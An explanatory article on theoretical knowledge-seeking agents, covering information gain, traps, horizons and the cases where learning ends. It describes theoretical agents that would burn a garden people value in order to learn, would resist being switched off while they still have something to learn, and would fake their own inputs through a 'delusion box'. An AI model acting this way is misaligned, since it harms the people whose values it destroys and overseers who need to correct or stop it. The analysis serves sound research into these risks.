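# Traps that end an agent's learning and catastrophes that destroy only what others value

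## What is a knowledge-seeking agent, and what is a trap?

A knowledge-seeking agent is a theoretical model of an artificial agent whose only goal is to gain information about which hypothesis correctly describes its environment. It comes from general reinforcement learning, the mathematical study of agents that learn to act in unknown environments. Most agents in that field pursue reward, a number they receive after each action that measures how well they are doing. A knowledge-seeking agent treats reward only as one more thing to observe. In the same field, a trap is a state or set of states that an agent cannot leave and from which it cannot reach something worth having.

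### Acting, observing and updating

In the standard set-up, an agent and an environment take turns. At each step the agent outputs an action, the environment changes in a way the agent usually cannot see directly, and the agent receives a percept, which consists of an observation and, ordinarily, a reward. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, a thesis built around a software demonstration of such agents, notes that the set-up is dualist, meaning that it puts the agent outside the environment, whereas a real machine is part of the world it acts on.

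The agent does not know which environment it faces. It starts with a hypothesis class, the set of possible worlds it considers, and a prior, the probability it gives each of them before acting. Every hypothesis ν is a complete recipe: for any history and any next action, it assigns a probability to each percept that might follow. Write w(ν) for the weight the agent now gives to ν, and ν(e) for the probability that ν assigns to the percept e. The agent's own forecast is the weighted average of all the recipes, which the literature calls the mixture:

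ξ(e) = Σ w(ν) · ν(e)

When e arrives, Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior:

w(ν | e) = w(ν) · ν(e) / ξ(e)

A hypothesis gains weight if it gave the percept a higher probability than the mixture did, and loses weight if it gave a lower one. If it gave the percept zero probability, its weight falls to zero and stays there whatever the agent perceives later. The posterior becomes the prior for the next step.

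Suppose a room contains a lever and a lamp, and the agent considers just two worlds, each with weight ½. In the first, pulling the lever always lights the lamp, and in the second it never does. The mixture then gives the lamp a ½ chance of lighting at the first pull. If it lights, the first world's weight goes to 1 and the second's to 0.

The theory usually works with a far larger class of environments, all those whose probabilities a computer program could calculate, and gives the simpler ones more prior weight. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes this weighted mixture as the "world model" of AIXI, the reward-seeking agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000 as an ideal of general intelligence. Even with so large a class, the theory depends heavily on the assumption that the true world is in it.

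### Information gain

How much did the first pull teach? Information gain measures how far an observation moves the agent's beliefs, as the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new beliefs from the old:

gain(e) = Σ w(ν | e) · log₂ [ w(ν | e) / w(ν) ]

With base-2 logarithms, the gain is measured in bits. When the agent pulls the lever and the lamp lights, the remaining hypothesis contributes 1 × log₂(1 / ½) = 1 and the ruled-out one contributes 0, so the agent gains exactly 1 bit. It would also have gained 1 bit if the lamp had stayed dark, with the two hypotheses swapped. A second pull yields log₂(1 / 1) = 0 bits, because the agent already knows what will happen and its posterior equals its prior. Similarly, any yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers yields one bit the first time it is reliably answered and nothing after that.

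An unreliable answer provides less information. If the lamp were wrong one time in ten, the first pull would leave the agent 90 per cent sure and yield about 0.53 bits, and a second pull would still provide some information.

Some authors, including Aslanides, define the gain of a percept differently, as the drop in the entropy (the total uncertainty) of the agent's beliefs. The two definitions can disagree about a single observation. If an agent is 90 per cent sure the lever works and then sees something that brings it back to even odds, its uncertainty grows. This is a loss of about 0.53 bits by the entropy measure but a gain of about 0.74 bits by the divergence measure. The two measures have the same average over everything the agent might see, and the agent's choices depend on that average because it has to choose its action before the percept arrives.

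Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Planning to Be Surprised*, proved that gains measured by the divergence add up in expectation, which makes planning possible. The expected gain of a two-step plan is the expected gain of the first step plus the expected gain of the second from wherever the first one leads. Gains already made need not add up this way. In a simulation with a thousand samples from a three-way lottery, the sum of the step-by-step gains climbed steadily while the distance between current beliefs and the original prior went up and down, because later evidence sometimes pulled the agent back toward its original beliefs.

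### An agent that only explores

Laurent Orseau introduced the name and the idea of a knowledge-seeking agent in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011). He objected that AIXI depends on rewards, which some "teacher" has to supply, and that it can settle into suboptimal behavior. He proposed an agent that has no teacher and whose goal is to explore its world entirely and optimally.

That first agent was built for deterministic worlds, where each hypothesis predicts a single percept for each history and action. It valued percepts to which its mixture gave a low probability. This is a sound proxy for learning in a deterministic world, since a percept can only be surprising if the agent is unsure which hypothesis is true. The proxy fails in stochastic worlds because noise is also surprising, but the agent learns nothing from it. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking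 Agents for Stochastic Environments*, therefore replaced surprise with information gain. They called the new agent KL-KSA, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and showed that it does not treat noise as information and that it learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. "Knowledge-seeking agent" below means this later kind unless otherwise noted.

A reward-seeking agent has to choose between trying new things (exploration) and sticking with the best thing it has found so far (exploitation), and at some point exploring is no longer worthwhile. AIXI reaches that point by design, and *From AGI to ASI* notes that it stops exploring once it is certain enough about its environment. A knowledge-seeking agent has no stock of known rewards to collect, and it gets zero reward from an action whose result it can already predict under every hypothesis. In an interview published in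 Muehlhauser (2013), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau said that for such an agent "exploration is exploitation".

The agent prefers whatever best separates the hypotheses it still takes seriously, rather than trying everything. A new experience that all of those hypotheses predicted equally well teaches it no more than a second pull of the lever. It may never be able to tell some hypotheses apart. Aslanides gives the example of a hypothesis that emeralds are green now but turn blue after next Tuesday. Until then, no experiment can distinguish it from the simpler hypothesis that emeralds stay green, and after Tuesday the same problem arises with a later date.

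*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) places knowledge-seeking agents in a broader class of agents that keep AIXI's learning machinery but replace reward with another utility function.

### The horizon

What such an agent does depends heavily on its horizon, meaning how far ahead it counts future gains when it chooses an action. With a horizon of one step it takes whichever action promises the most bits right now. With a longer one it follows the rule that Sun and colleagues derived, in which the value of an action a after history h, with τ steps left, is

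value(h, a, τ) = expected gain of a + expected value of the best plan for the remaining τ − 1 steps

The second term depends on where the action leaves the agent. A dull walk down a corridor scores zero on the first term but may score highly on the second if it leads to a laboratory. A lifetime knowledge-seeker applies the rule over its whole life to maximize total expected information gain.

If the agent's life has no end, its total expected gain may be unbounded. For a coin of unknown bias, Sun and colleagues show that the expected gain over T flips grows roughly with the logarithm of T, which rises slowly but without limit. There are two usual remedies. One is a prior with finite entropy, which caps the total because no agent can expect to remove more uncertainty than it started with. The other is discounting, where a gain k steps away counts for only γᵏ of its size, with γ below 1. Discounting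 in effect restores a finite horizon. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) defines this effective horizon as the number of steps that contain all but a small fraction of the total weight. With γ = 0.99 and a fraction of 5 per cent, it is 299 steps, and what happens later hardly affects the agent's choice.

### Traps, and worlds without them

Horizons matter so much because the losses from a trap come late. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, describe a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but runs through a crowd, where there is a 1 per cent chance on each trip that someone destroys the robot. A safe route takes 20 steps. The crowded route earns more per trip on average, about 89 points against 80. But if the robot has to pick one route for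 good, the safe route has the higher expected total once the robot plans for 23 trips or more. Over an endless series of trips, the crowded route's expected total is only about 8,900 points, while the safe route's total keeps growing.

If every step carries at least some fixed risk ε of falling into a state with no way back, the chance of having avoided such a state after t steps is at most (1 − ε)ᵗ, which goes to zero as t grows. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a paper on robots and other learners that nobody resets after a failure, concludes that an agent facing this risk ends up permanently trapped unless it can avoid the hazard completely. A trap can also be a region of many states that the agent can move around in forever but never leave. Traps that damage the agent itself are possible even in the dualist set-up. Orseau pointed out to Muehlhauser that an agent can predict that a falling anvil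 would destroy its sensors and limbs, after which no information would reach it.

An environment is ergodic, in the sense that matters here, if every state can be reached again from every other. Such an environment has no traps, because no mistake is permanent. Leike reserves "ergodic" for worlds where the agent gets from any state to any other whatever policy it follows, and calls a world "weakly communicating" if some policy would do it. The weaker condition is enough to make mistakes reversible, though it doesn't guarantee that the agent will find the way back soon. Baumann and colleagues also use a sense from statistics, in which a process is ergodic if one agent's average over a very long run equals the average over very many agents at one moment. The delivery robot example shows how the two senses connect, since the average over many robots looks fine for a while even though the fate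 of any single robot does not.

Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes ergodicity or something close to it, partly because researchers test their algorithms in environments that can be restarted. An agent that loses an Atari game can play it again, as Leike observes, whereas a robot that drives off a cliff cannot learn from the mistake. There is also a stronger, mathematical reason, which *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent must choose between two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Since the agent has no evidence about which is which, no algorithm can guarantee a good outcome.

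Theorists usually measure learning by regret, the gap between the reward an agent collects and what the best policy would have collected, and they want the average gap per step to shrink to zero over time. One wrong choice at the fork prevents that permanently. Standard regret bounds therefore depend on the absence of traps. Leike cites one in which regret grows in proportion to the environment's diameter, the average number of steps it takes to get from one state to any other. A single trap makes the diameter infinite, so the bound no longer limits regret.

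Theorists who want a theorem therefore need a way around this dilemma. They can reset the agent from time to time, assume that a way back always exists, or change what counts as success. The last option is the least obvious and perhaps the most misleading. Asymptotic optimality, a popular standard for general environments, requires only that an agent eventually does as well as is possible from its current situation. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) point out in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that every policy does equally well once an agent is in a trap, so the agent then counts as optimal regardless of how it got there.

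Under the ergodicity assumption, an agent can recover from every error, so trying every action is a sensible way to learn, and the order in which it tries them affects only how fast it learns. Without the assumption, trying every action is dangerous because some errors may be permanent. Cohen and colleagues compare this with algorithms designed for one tidy kind of noise, which often do only slightly worse on the untidy kind found in practice. An algorithm designed for a world without traps can't be expected to do only slightly worse in a world with them, because its designers left out permanent failure.

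All of these results concern reward, and a trap is bad only relative to some objective. The destroyed robot is a loss to whoever wanted deliveries. A library with endless books and no exit would end a courier's deliveries for good, but it would be no misfortune for a reader. An agent whose goal was accurate prediction might even seek out a trap. Orseau described to Muehlhauser a place where every observation is the same whatever the agent does, so the agent's predictions there are perfect. He was warning against confusing that goal with the search for knowledge. This leaves the question of which traps are bad for an agent that wants only information.

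## How can a state destroy learning, external value, both or neither?

It is enough to sort these losses by how much the agent can still learn from its present position and how much of what people value its actions can still secure. Both quantities are easy to compute in a small example. An agent stands in a hallway near a laboratory that holds eight unknown bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The agent can read one bit per step. It already knows everything about a garden, which is worth 100 to people on some agreed scale. The agent considers 2⁸ = 256 worlds, one for each setting of the bits, and gives them equal weight.

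### What the agent can still learn

The remaining learnable information after a history h is the most information the agent can expect to gain over a horizon of m steps:

R(h) = maximum over plans π of E[ information gain over the next m steps | h, π ]

A plan covers every contingency, so it can include instructions such as "if the first bit is 1, leave". The expectation uses the agent's mixture ξ, so R(h) is the agent's own estimate. If entering the laboratory takes one step, R in the hallway is 8 bits for any horizon of nine steps or more, but 3 bits for a horizon of four.

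Earlier papers use this quantity under other names. Sun and colleagues call it the maximum curiosity value. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, call it the optimal information-seeking value and describe an agent, BayesExp, that explores while the value is above a threshold and otherwise pursues reward. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, give their agent Inq a graded version of this rule, in which the chance of starting an "expedition" of a given length rises with the information it is expected to yield, up to a maximum probability.

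What does R depend on? Take a single plan, and let e now stand for the whole sequence of percepts that might arrive over the m steps. The expected gain is the average of gain(e) under the mixture. By Bayes' rule, ξ(e) · w(ν | e) equals w(ν) · ν(e), and w(ν | e) / w(ν) equals ν(e) / ξ(e). Substituting both gives

Σₑ ξ(e) · gain(e) = Σ w(ν) Σₑ ν(e) · log₂ [ ν(e) / ξ(e) ]

The right-hand side is the mutual information between the true hypothesis and the future percepts, or how much knowing one would reveal about the other. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) writes the value of a knowledge-seeker's actions directly in this form. If every hypothesis gives the coming percepts the same probabilities, each ν(e) equals ξ(e), every logarithm is zero, and the agent learns nothing. The agent learns more from a plan when the hypotheses disagree more about what percepts will follow.

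The same quantity is also the entropy of the agent's present beliefs minus the entropy it expects to have at the end. With a finite or countable list of hypotheses, entropy cannot be negative, so

R(h) ≤ H(h) = − Σ w(ν) · log₂ w(ν)

In the hallway, the entropy and R are both 8 bits. If two of the bits were in a safe that nobody could open, the entropy would still be 8 bits, but R would be 6 because it excludes ignorance that no plan can remove.

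The bound is only useful if the entropy is finite. Inq's prior gives each world a weight proportional to 2^(−K(1+ε)), where K is the length of the shortest program that computes the world and the small ε makes the entropy finite. If R is infinite, losing a finite part of it doesn't change the total, and discounting does not always make the total finite. Sun and colleagues describe a world in which slot machines with more and more possible outcomes become available so quickly that the discounted total still diverges.

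Even a finite R is hard to calculate. The method of Sun and colleagues checks every pair of action and observation at each step, so with four actions, two observations and a nine-step horizon, it checks 8⁹ (about 134 million) branches. For the class of worlds that the universal theory uses, Leike and Hutter proved that a program can approach the value through successive approximations but cannot calculate how close its current approximation is.

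### What people can still keep

The second quantity, the best external value achievable from h, has the same form:

W(h) = maximum over plans π of E[ external value | h, π, true environment μ ]

This construction is analogous to the optimal value that Leike defines for reward. But while an agent receives reward as part of its percepts, the worth of the garden may never appear in anything the agent perceives. W also uses the true environment instead of the agent's beliefs, because the garden burns or survives regardless of what the agent expects.

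An outside observer can score the same plans on both scales, but W plays no part in a knowledge-seeker's choices.

Both definitions use the best available plan, so setbacks the agent could reverse in time have little effect on either quantity. A locked laboratory does not lower R much if the agent has the key, and a fire does not lower W much if the agent can replant the garden. A large, lasting drop in R or W is therefore a loss the agent cannot repair.

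### How learning can end

Learning can end because observations stop, which is how *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) defines an agent's death. In the paper's model, a hypothesis may assign the possible next percepts probabilities that add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the probability that no percept comes. The agent chooses each action in response to its latest percept, so if none comes it never acts again. The paper proves that a reward-maximizer would behave identically if death were instead modeled as a "death-state" in which the agent receives the same zero-reward percept forever.

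A knowledge-seeker gains no information after death in either model, but the models differ slightly at the moment of death. Suppose the agent believes a button has a 50% chance of being fatal. If death arrives as a percept, the agent learns whether the button is fatal even if it dies, so the expected gain from pressing it is 1 bit. If death means that no percept arrives, the agent learns only if it survives, so the expected gain is half a bit.

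Agents that value surprise instead of information can also choose badly when an action might bring no percept. In an example from Leike and Hutter, one action brings a percept only one time in ten, but that percept reveals which of two worlds is real. Another action brings the same percept in both worlds, half the time. An entropy-seeking agent that doesn't correct for the probability of getting no percept scores the revealing action at about 0.43 and the useless one at 0.5, so it picks the useless one.

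Learning can also end because the agent's observations no longer depend on its actions. In their 2020 paper on curiosity, Cohen and colleagues offer this as one possible meaning of "destruction" (another is that all future rewards are zero), but they deliberately leave the term open. An agent can lose control and still learn, however. If someone straps it to a chair in the hallway and a loudspeaker reads out the eight bits, it learns all eight even though its actions have no effect. Its learning ends only if its open questions require an experiment it can no longer perform, or if the stream it receives has no bearing on them, such as a camera feed of a blank wall.

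Finally, the agent may be free to look and act but confined to a region where its remaining hypotheses all make the same predictions. An agent locked in the catalogued garden can walk around and examine the roses indefinitely without learning anything about the bits, since all 256 worlds contain the same roses. Sun and colleagues give a simpler example, in which the agent's predictions depend only on the sign of an unknown number, so it can learn the sign but nothing else about the number.

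Novelty does not help a knowledge-seeker in such a place. In one of Aslanides's experiments, a noise source held the attention of agents that seek entropy, while the agent that seeks information gain kept exploring normally. A television showing random static would therefore give a confined knowledge-seeker endless unpredictable pictures but no information about the bits. An agent could also cut itself off from new information. Ring and Orseau studied several kinds of agent, including a knowledge-seeking one, that could modify their own inputs through a "delusion box". If an agent replaces its view of the world with a program it has written and fully understands, it already knows every frame and learns nothing from watching.

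In the formula for mutual information, R is zero exactly when no available plan leads to percepts to which the remaining hypotheses assign different probabilities. Confinement is the general case of this, and silence and loss of control are two ways to bring it about. The distinction still matters in practice because a dead agent is easy to recognize, while an agent in the garden looks healthy and busy.

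### Nothing left to learn

R is also zero for an agent that has read all eight bits, but in that case zero is the normal result of successful learning. Cohen and colleagues proved that Inq's chance of exploring goes to zero over time, because a prior with finite entropy leaves it only a finite amount of information to gain.

Entropy separates some of these cases. The agent that has read everything has zero entropy, while the agent locked in the garden before reading anything still has 8 bits. But positive entropy with zero R does not prove that the agent has lost anything, because some information, like the two bits in the unopenable safe, was never within reach.

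To identify a loss, one has to compare what the agent could have learned with what it can learn after a given action. The rule of Sun and colleagues for valuing actions supplies the comparison:

loss(h, a) = R(h) − value(h, a, m)

The second term is the expected gain from action a plus what the agent expects to be able to learn afterwards. The best action has a loss of zero, because it reduces what is left to learn only by what the agent learns. Entering the garden for good from the hallway has a loss of 8 bits if the agent has read none of the eight bits, 5 if it has read three, and 0 if it has read them all.

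A learning trap can now be defined exactly as a state that the agent entered at a substantial loss and from which it cannot return to learning, so R stays at or near zero however long the horizon is. This definition is also constructed from the published value functions and is not standard. The horizon condition excludes states that only delay learning. With exactly nine steps left, an agent that wastes one step loses a bit, but would recover it if it had a tenth step. Whether a state is a trap also depends on the agent's history. The locked garden is a learning trap for an agent that has read nothing, but harmless to one that has finished reading.

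A fall in R is also not enough to show that an action was a mistake. An agent that expects a hundred unread books in a box and finds it empty has much less left to learn, but opening the box was not a mistake, because the books were never there. Leike notes that there is no limit on how much the information-seeking value can change in one step, and it can rise as well as fall. The loss formula allows for this by averaging over what the agent might have found.

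### Traps in fact and traps in belief

R depends on the agent's beliefs, but whether the agent can leave a state depends on the true environment. A state is a learning trap in fact if, in that environment, no plan leads out and nothing inside provides evidence about the open questions. It is a trap in belief if these conditions hold under the agent's own mixture, and a state can be either kind of trap without being the other.

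Suppose that one door in the hallway leads to the laboratory, but the agent is 90 per cent sure that it leads to a sealed cell. The agent expects to gain 0.47 bits from finding out where the door leads and 0.8 bits from the one-in-ten chance of gaining 8 in the laboratory, or about 1.27 bits in total. If another door is certain to lead to a laboratory that also offers 8 bits, the agent takes that one and may never discover that it was wrong about the first.

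The opposite error can persist even after the agent is in the trap. An agent in a sealed cell may go on hoping that the door will open. Cohen and colleagues give an example about reward with the same structure. Their agent starts with even odds that a certain action will never yield reward, and it spreads the other half of its probability over every possible date at which the action might begin to. When the action fails at step 100, the agent still sees 1 chance in 103 that it will yield reward later. If the action were trying the handle of the cell, the eight bits outside would still contribute 8/103, or about 0.08 bits, to R. This contribution keeps falling but never reaches zero, which is why the definition of a learning trap says "at or near zero".

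Martin and colleagues proved that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying on the path it actually follows goes to zero, whatever the true risk. Each percept is evidence against the hypotheses that predicted death by then, and an agent that does die makes no further updates. The estimate can stay high for paths the agent has not taken. This bias comes from how the agent updates, not from its reward, so a knowledge-seeker with the same mixture should have it too.

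### Four doors

The hallway now has four doors, each of which locks behind the agent. The agent knows what every door does, so mistaken beliefs play no part in the example. It has at least nine steps left, and nothing it does after choosing can affect the garden.

| Door | What happens | R afterwards | W afterwards | Kind of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The agent enters a sealed cell and the garden survives | 0 bits | 100 | Learning trap |
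| B | The garden burns and the agent enters the laboratory | 8 bits | 0 | Value-only catastrophe |
| C | The garden burns and the agent enters a sealed cell | 0 bits | 0 | Both |
| D | The agent enters the laboratory and the garden survives | 8 bits | 100 | Neither |

Going through a door teaches the agent nothing, because it already knows what will happen. Even the fire behind doors B and C has the same result in all 256 worlds. If the garden had contained an uncatalogued beetle, burning it would also have destroyed information. Door B leads to a value-only catastrophe, in which W falls permanently but R is as high as it would have been without the fire.

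An agent that maximizes information gain ranks the doors B = D > A = C, while someone who cares only about the garden ranks them A = D > B = C. The two rankings put A and B in opposite orders. If those were the only doors, the agent would burn the garden to read eight bits, and people who cared about the garden would want the agent in the cell. The agent would choose B over A however much the garden was worth, even if it were a million instead of 100.

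With all four doors available, the agent is indifferent between B and D. Leike remarks that it does not matter how an agent breaks such a tie, which is true by the agent's own measure. By the other measure, the choice makes a difference of 100, and a coin flip would save the garden half the time. A small change can also break the tie. Suppose the agent discounts each step by a factor of 0.99 and the corridor behind door D is one step longer. Door B is then worth about 7.65 bits and door D about 7.57, so the agent chooses B and burns the garden. If the longer corridor were behind door B, the garden would survive, but only because the route through D was shorter.

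Both objectives rank door C last or equal last. Orseau and colleagues proved that their agent avoids actions leading to inescapable traps, so here it avoids both A and C. It would refuse door C just as firmly if there were no garden, but an observer who saw only that refusal might conclude that it was protecting the garden. To tell the two motives apart, the observer would have to offer it door B.

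## Why does a lifetime knowledge-seeker avoid states that end its learning?

A knowledge-seeker's design includes no rule about traps. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), a survey of such agents, notes that in code a knowledge-seeking agent differs from the Bayesian reward-seeker only in its utility function. Its refusal to enter the sealed cell must therefore come from how it adds up information.

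### What a plan is worth

KL-KSA, the agent that Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter defined in 2013, chooses the plan with the highest expected information gain over the rest of its life. In the form that Leike and Hutter give, with simplified notation, the value of a plan π after a history h is

V(π, h) = Σₑ Σ w(ν | h) · ν(e | h, π) · log₂ [ ν(e | h, π) / ξ(e | h, π) ]

Here e runs over every sequence of percepts that could arrive before the agent's life ends, and the inner sum runs over the hypotheses ν. The highest value any plan reaches is R(h), the remaining learnable information.

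V is never negative, because the inner sum for each sequence e equals ξ(e) times the information gain from e, and that gain is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is at least zero. A plan from which the agent learns nothing has a value of zero, the lowest possible.

The gains also add up over time. A hypothesis gives two percepts in a row the probability ν(e₁) · ν(e₂ | e₁), the mixture's probability factors in the same way, and the logarithm turns the products into sums:

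log₂ [ ν(e₁e₂) / ξ(e₁e₂) ] = log₂ [ ν(e₁) / ξ(e₁) ] + log₂ [ ν(e₂ | e₁) / ξ(e₂ | e₁) ]

Averaging both sides gives Sun and colleagues' rule for adding up expected gains. We can split a life this way at any moment, including when the agent enters a trap.

In a learning trap, the remaining hypotheses all make the same predictions, so the agent can learn nothing more. A plan that enters a trap at step k is therefore worth only what the agent learns up to and including step k.

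Suppose the agent expects to learn g bits by entering a trap and A bits by following the best plan that stays out. It stays out whenever A is greater than g. For the sealed cell, g is 0 and A is 8. If an inscription inside the cell answered five other open questions, g would be 5, and an agent with time to read six of the laboratory's bits would still learn more there. But if the agent can leave the laboratory, it does better still by reading all eight bits first and entering the cell last, which yields 13 bits over 11 steps. So the agent has no aversion to traps as such, and only puts off entering one until it has nothing left to learn outside.

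The same calculation covers traps that the agent might fall into by bad luck. Suppose that a short corridor to the laboratory collapses one time in ten and buries anyone inside, and that every hypothesis assigns this same probability to a collapse. The short route is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 bits. A safe detour of a thousand steps is worth the full 8 bits if the agent will still have time to read everything when it arrives, so a lifetime knowledge-seeker would then take the detour. An agent that discounted the future heavily would not take it.

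An agent doesn't have to plan perfectly to avoid these traps. Leike and Hutter study agents whose plans always come within some margin ε of the best possible value. If ε is 0.1 bits, the agent may make many small mistakes, but it can't enter the sealed cell from the hallway, because it would lose 8 bits by doing so.

### What the 2013 paper proves

Orseau and colleagues define KL-KSA for any countable class of environments, including stochastic ones, and any prior over that class. They show that the agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. Because the agent chooses actions using its own mixture over the environments, it is protected from traps that its hypotheses lead it to expect, but not necessarily from others.

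The agent's caution about traps comes from the sum over its lifetime. A second theorem from the same paper adds nothing to that caution, though it can look like a stronger guarantee. As Leike and Hutter report it, the value of the agent's policy converges to the optimal value in every deterministic computable environment, with probability 1. This theorem has the same loophole that Cohen and colleagues found in asymptotic optimality for reward-seekers. In the sealed cell, the agent's policy and the best policy are both worth 0, which satisfies the theorem.

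The paper also proves that KL-KSA learns to predict the results of actions it does not take. A Bayesian reward-seeker generally learns to predict only the results of its own policy. The knowledge-seeker learns more because, if its remaining hypotheses disagreed about an untried action, it would expect to gain information by trying it. Since its uncertainty is finite, these gains eventually run out, and the agent can then predict the results of the actions it still leaves untried.

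An agent cannot learn about a fatal trap by entering it. Martin and colleagues describe a world with one safe action and one that amounts to jumping off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, and it keeps believing that the jump might kill it, because nothing it observes on the safe path is evidence about the jump. A knowledge-seeker whose hypotheses apply one law to all falling bodies can learn what would happen to itself by dropping a stone over the edge.

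However, the theorem about untaken actions can only cover actions that are still open to the agent. An agent locked in the garden on its first day will learn to predict the results of everything it can do there, but it will never learn to predict the laboratory's bits.

### Predicting well and learning

A small calculation supports Orseau's warning that an agent seeking perfect predictions might enter a trap. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, define such an agent, which earns one point for each percept it predicts correctly. Suppose it has 100 steps to live and must choose between the laboratory and the sealed cell. In the cell it predicts every percept and earns 100 points. In the laboratory it predicts the first step, guesses eight fair bits and gets about four right, then predicts the remaining 91 steps, which contain nothing new. That comes to about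 96 points, so it chooses the cell. It loses half a point on average for each bit it reads, and learning raises its score only if it prevents more errors later, but in the cell there are no later errors to prevent.

A knowledge-seeker with the same beliefs scores the laboratory at 8 bits and the cell at 0. The term log₂ [ν(e) / ξ(e)] measures how much better the hypothesis ν forecast the percepts than the agent did, so V is the amount by which the agent expects its forecasts to fall short of those of the true hypothesis. A prediction-seeker wants this shortfall to be small, and a trap reduces it to zero at once, whereas a knowledge-seeker looks for situations where the shortfall is large because observation can correct its beliefs there.

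### Death under different objectives

A knowledge-seeker and a reward-seeker both assign death a value of zero, but for a reward-seeker zero can be worse or better than staying alive, depending on the rewards it would get by living. Martin and colleagues consider a reward-seeker that knows its true environment and always has some option whose value is not zero. They prove that it avoids any action that brings certain and immediate death if its rewards are never negative, and takes such an action whenever one is available if its rewards are always negative.

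Suppose an agent earns 0.7 per step and has ten steps left. Living is worth 7 and dying is worth 0. A programmer then subtracts 1 from every reward, so rewards range from −1 to 0 instead of from 0 to 1. Living is now worth −3 and dying is still worth 0, so the agent kills itself. Such a shift would normally not affect the agent's choice, because it lowers the score of every plan by the same amount. Here it leaves the score for dying unchanged, because a dead agent receives no rewards. The programmer can fix this by modeling death as a state with its own reward.

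Martin and colleagues suggest that this effect might serve as a tripwire, in which an agent destroys itself once it becomes able to. They add that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk.

Learning nothing scores zero information gain, so no programmer has to choose the zero point. Since every plan for staying alive scores at least zero, the agent never strictly prefers certain death. But once it has read all eight bits and no other question is open, living and dying both score 0, and the agent is indifferent between them.

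The guarantee fails if designers subtract a penalty from the agent's score for each time step. With a penalty of one bit per step, the nine-step trip to the laboratory yields 8 bits and loses 9, for a score of −1. Immediate death scores 0, so the agent dies without reading anything. With a penalty of half a bit, the trip scores 3.5 and the agent makes it, but it prefers death as soon as it has read the last bit. A small penalty for energy or computing time would be natural to add to a real system, but it would bring back the problem that Martin and colleagues found with reward.

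Without such a penalty, an agent that still has something to learn has a reason to resist anyone who tries to switch it off, because being switched off would end its learning, just as the sealed cell would.

### Does missing probability mean death?

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter dispute Martin and colleagues' reading of missing probability as the chance of death. Probability goes missing in the universal theory because the hypotheses are programs, and a program may run forever without producing its next output. No algorithm can identify all the programs that will do this, so the mixture must include them. Wyeth and Hutter argue that it is just as natural to treat the missing probability as ignorance. On that reading, a program that stops making predictions is a defective hypothesis and provides no evidence that the agent is in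 danger. They know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to coincide with a real chance of death.

On the ignorance reading, a hypothesis with missing probability represents a family of complete hypotheses that each distribute the missing probability differently over what might happen next. One cautious rule scores each plan by the worst member of the family. If rewards are never negative and can be 0, the worst continuation is zero reward forever, and Wyeth and Hutter prove that the score is the same as if the agent had died.

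With other rewards, the two readings can lead to opposite choices. In one of the paper's examples, action 1 gives a reward of 1 and action 2 gives a reward of 2, but action 2 has a ½ chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The reward at step t is multiplied by 2⁻ᵗ. If the ending is death, always taking action 2 is worth 2/3 and always taking action 1 is worth 1. If the ending is ignorance and the lowest possible reward is 1, the worst continuation is a reward of 1 at every step, so always taking action 2 is worth 4/3 and becomes the better policy. By the same reasoning, an agent with rewards between −1 and 0 would stop seeking such endings, because the worst continuation would be −1 at every step. According to the paper, ignorance does not by itself justify pessimism, so assuming the worst continuation is only one option.

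How the missing probability is interpreted also changes how much a knowledge-seeker expects to learn. In Leike and Hutter's example, the probabilities of the percepts that could follow the revealing action add up to only 0.1. If the missing 0.9 is the chance that the agent dies, the agent expects to learn 0.1 bits from the action. If it is a defect in the hypotheses, and the agent corrects it by rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1, the agent expects to learn a full bit.

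Neither figure is negative, but that depends on treating the shortfall consistently. Leike and Hutter's printed formula rescales the mixture but not the individual hypotheses. Applied literally to their example, it gives the revealing action about −0.23 bits and the useless action −0.5. Certain death contributes no terms to the sum and scores 0, so an agent built on the literal formula would prefer death to either action. Rescaling both the mixture and the hypotheses, or neither, removes the anomaly.

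### Agents that can fake their inputs

Ring and Orseau's delusion box lets an agent make its own inputs. The box sits between the agent and an "inner environment". At each step, the agent sends an action to the inner environment and a program to the box. The box runs the program on the inner environment's output and gives the result to the agent. At first, the box passes the output through unchanged.

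Ring and Orseau compare four agents with access to the box. They then let the environment read and rewrite the agent's program, which they had assumed was safe, and add a fifth agent that cares only about keeping its original program.

| Agent | What it maximizes | What it does with the box | What changes when its program is at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Total reward | Sets its reward to the maximum | It behaves like the survival agent |
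| Goal | Reaching a goal once, the sooner the better | Fakes the observations that mark success | It may look for a safe place first, depending on the goal |
| Prediction | Number of correct predictions | Feeds itself a predictable sequence | It protects its program but blinds itself to threats |
| Survival | Time with its original program | Avoids the box, unless the environment punishes that | It can stop exploring |
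| Knowledge | Prior weight of the hypotheses it rules out | Does not use it consistently | It protects its program and keeps learning |

An agent may delude itself even when it is unsure that the box exists. The reward agent starts using the box once its probability that the box exists exceeds 1 / (2 − r), if not before, where r is the average reward it expects without the box. If it expects 0.5 per step, the threshold is about 67 per cent. The goal agent's threshold can be far lower because its utility halves with every step of delay. If faking success takes three steps and achieving it takes ten, a probability above 2⁻⁷, or about 0.8 per cent, is enough.

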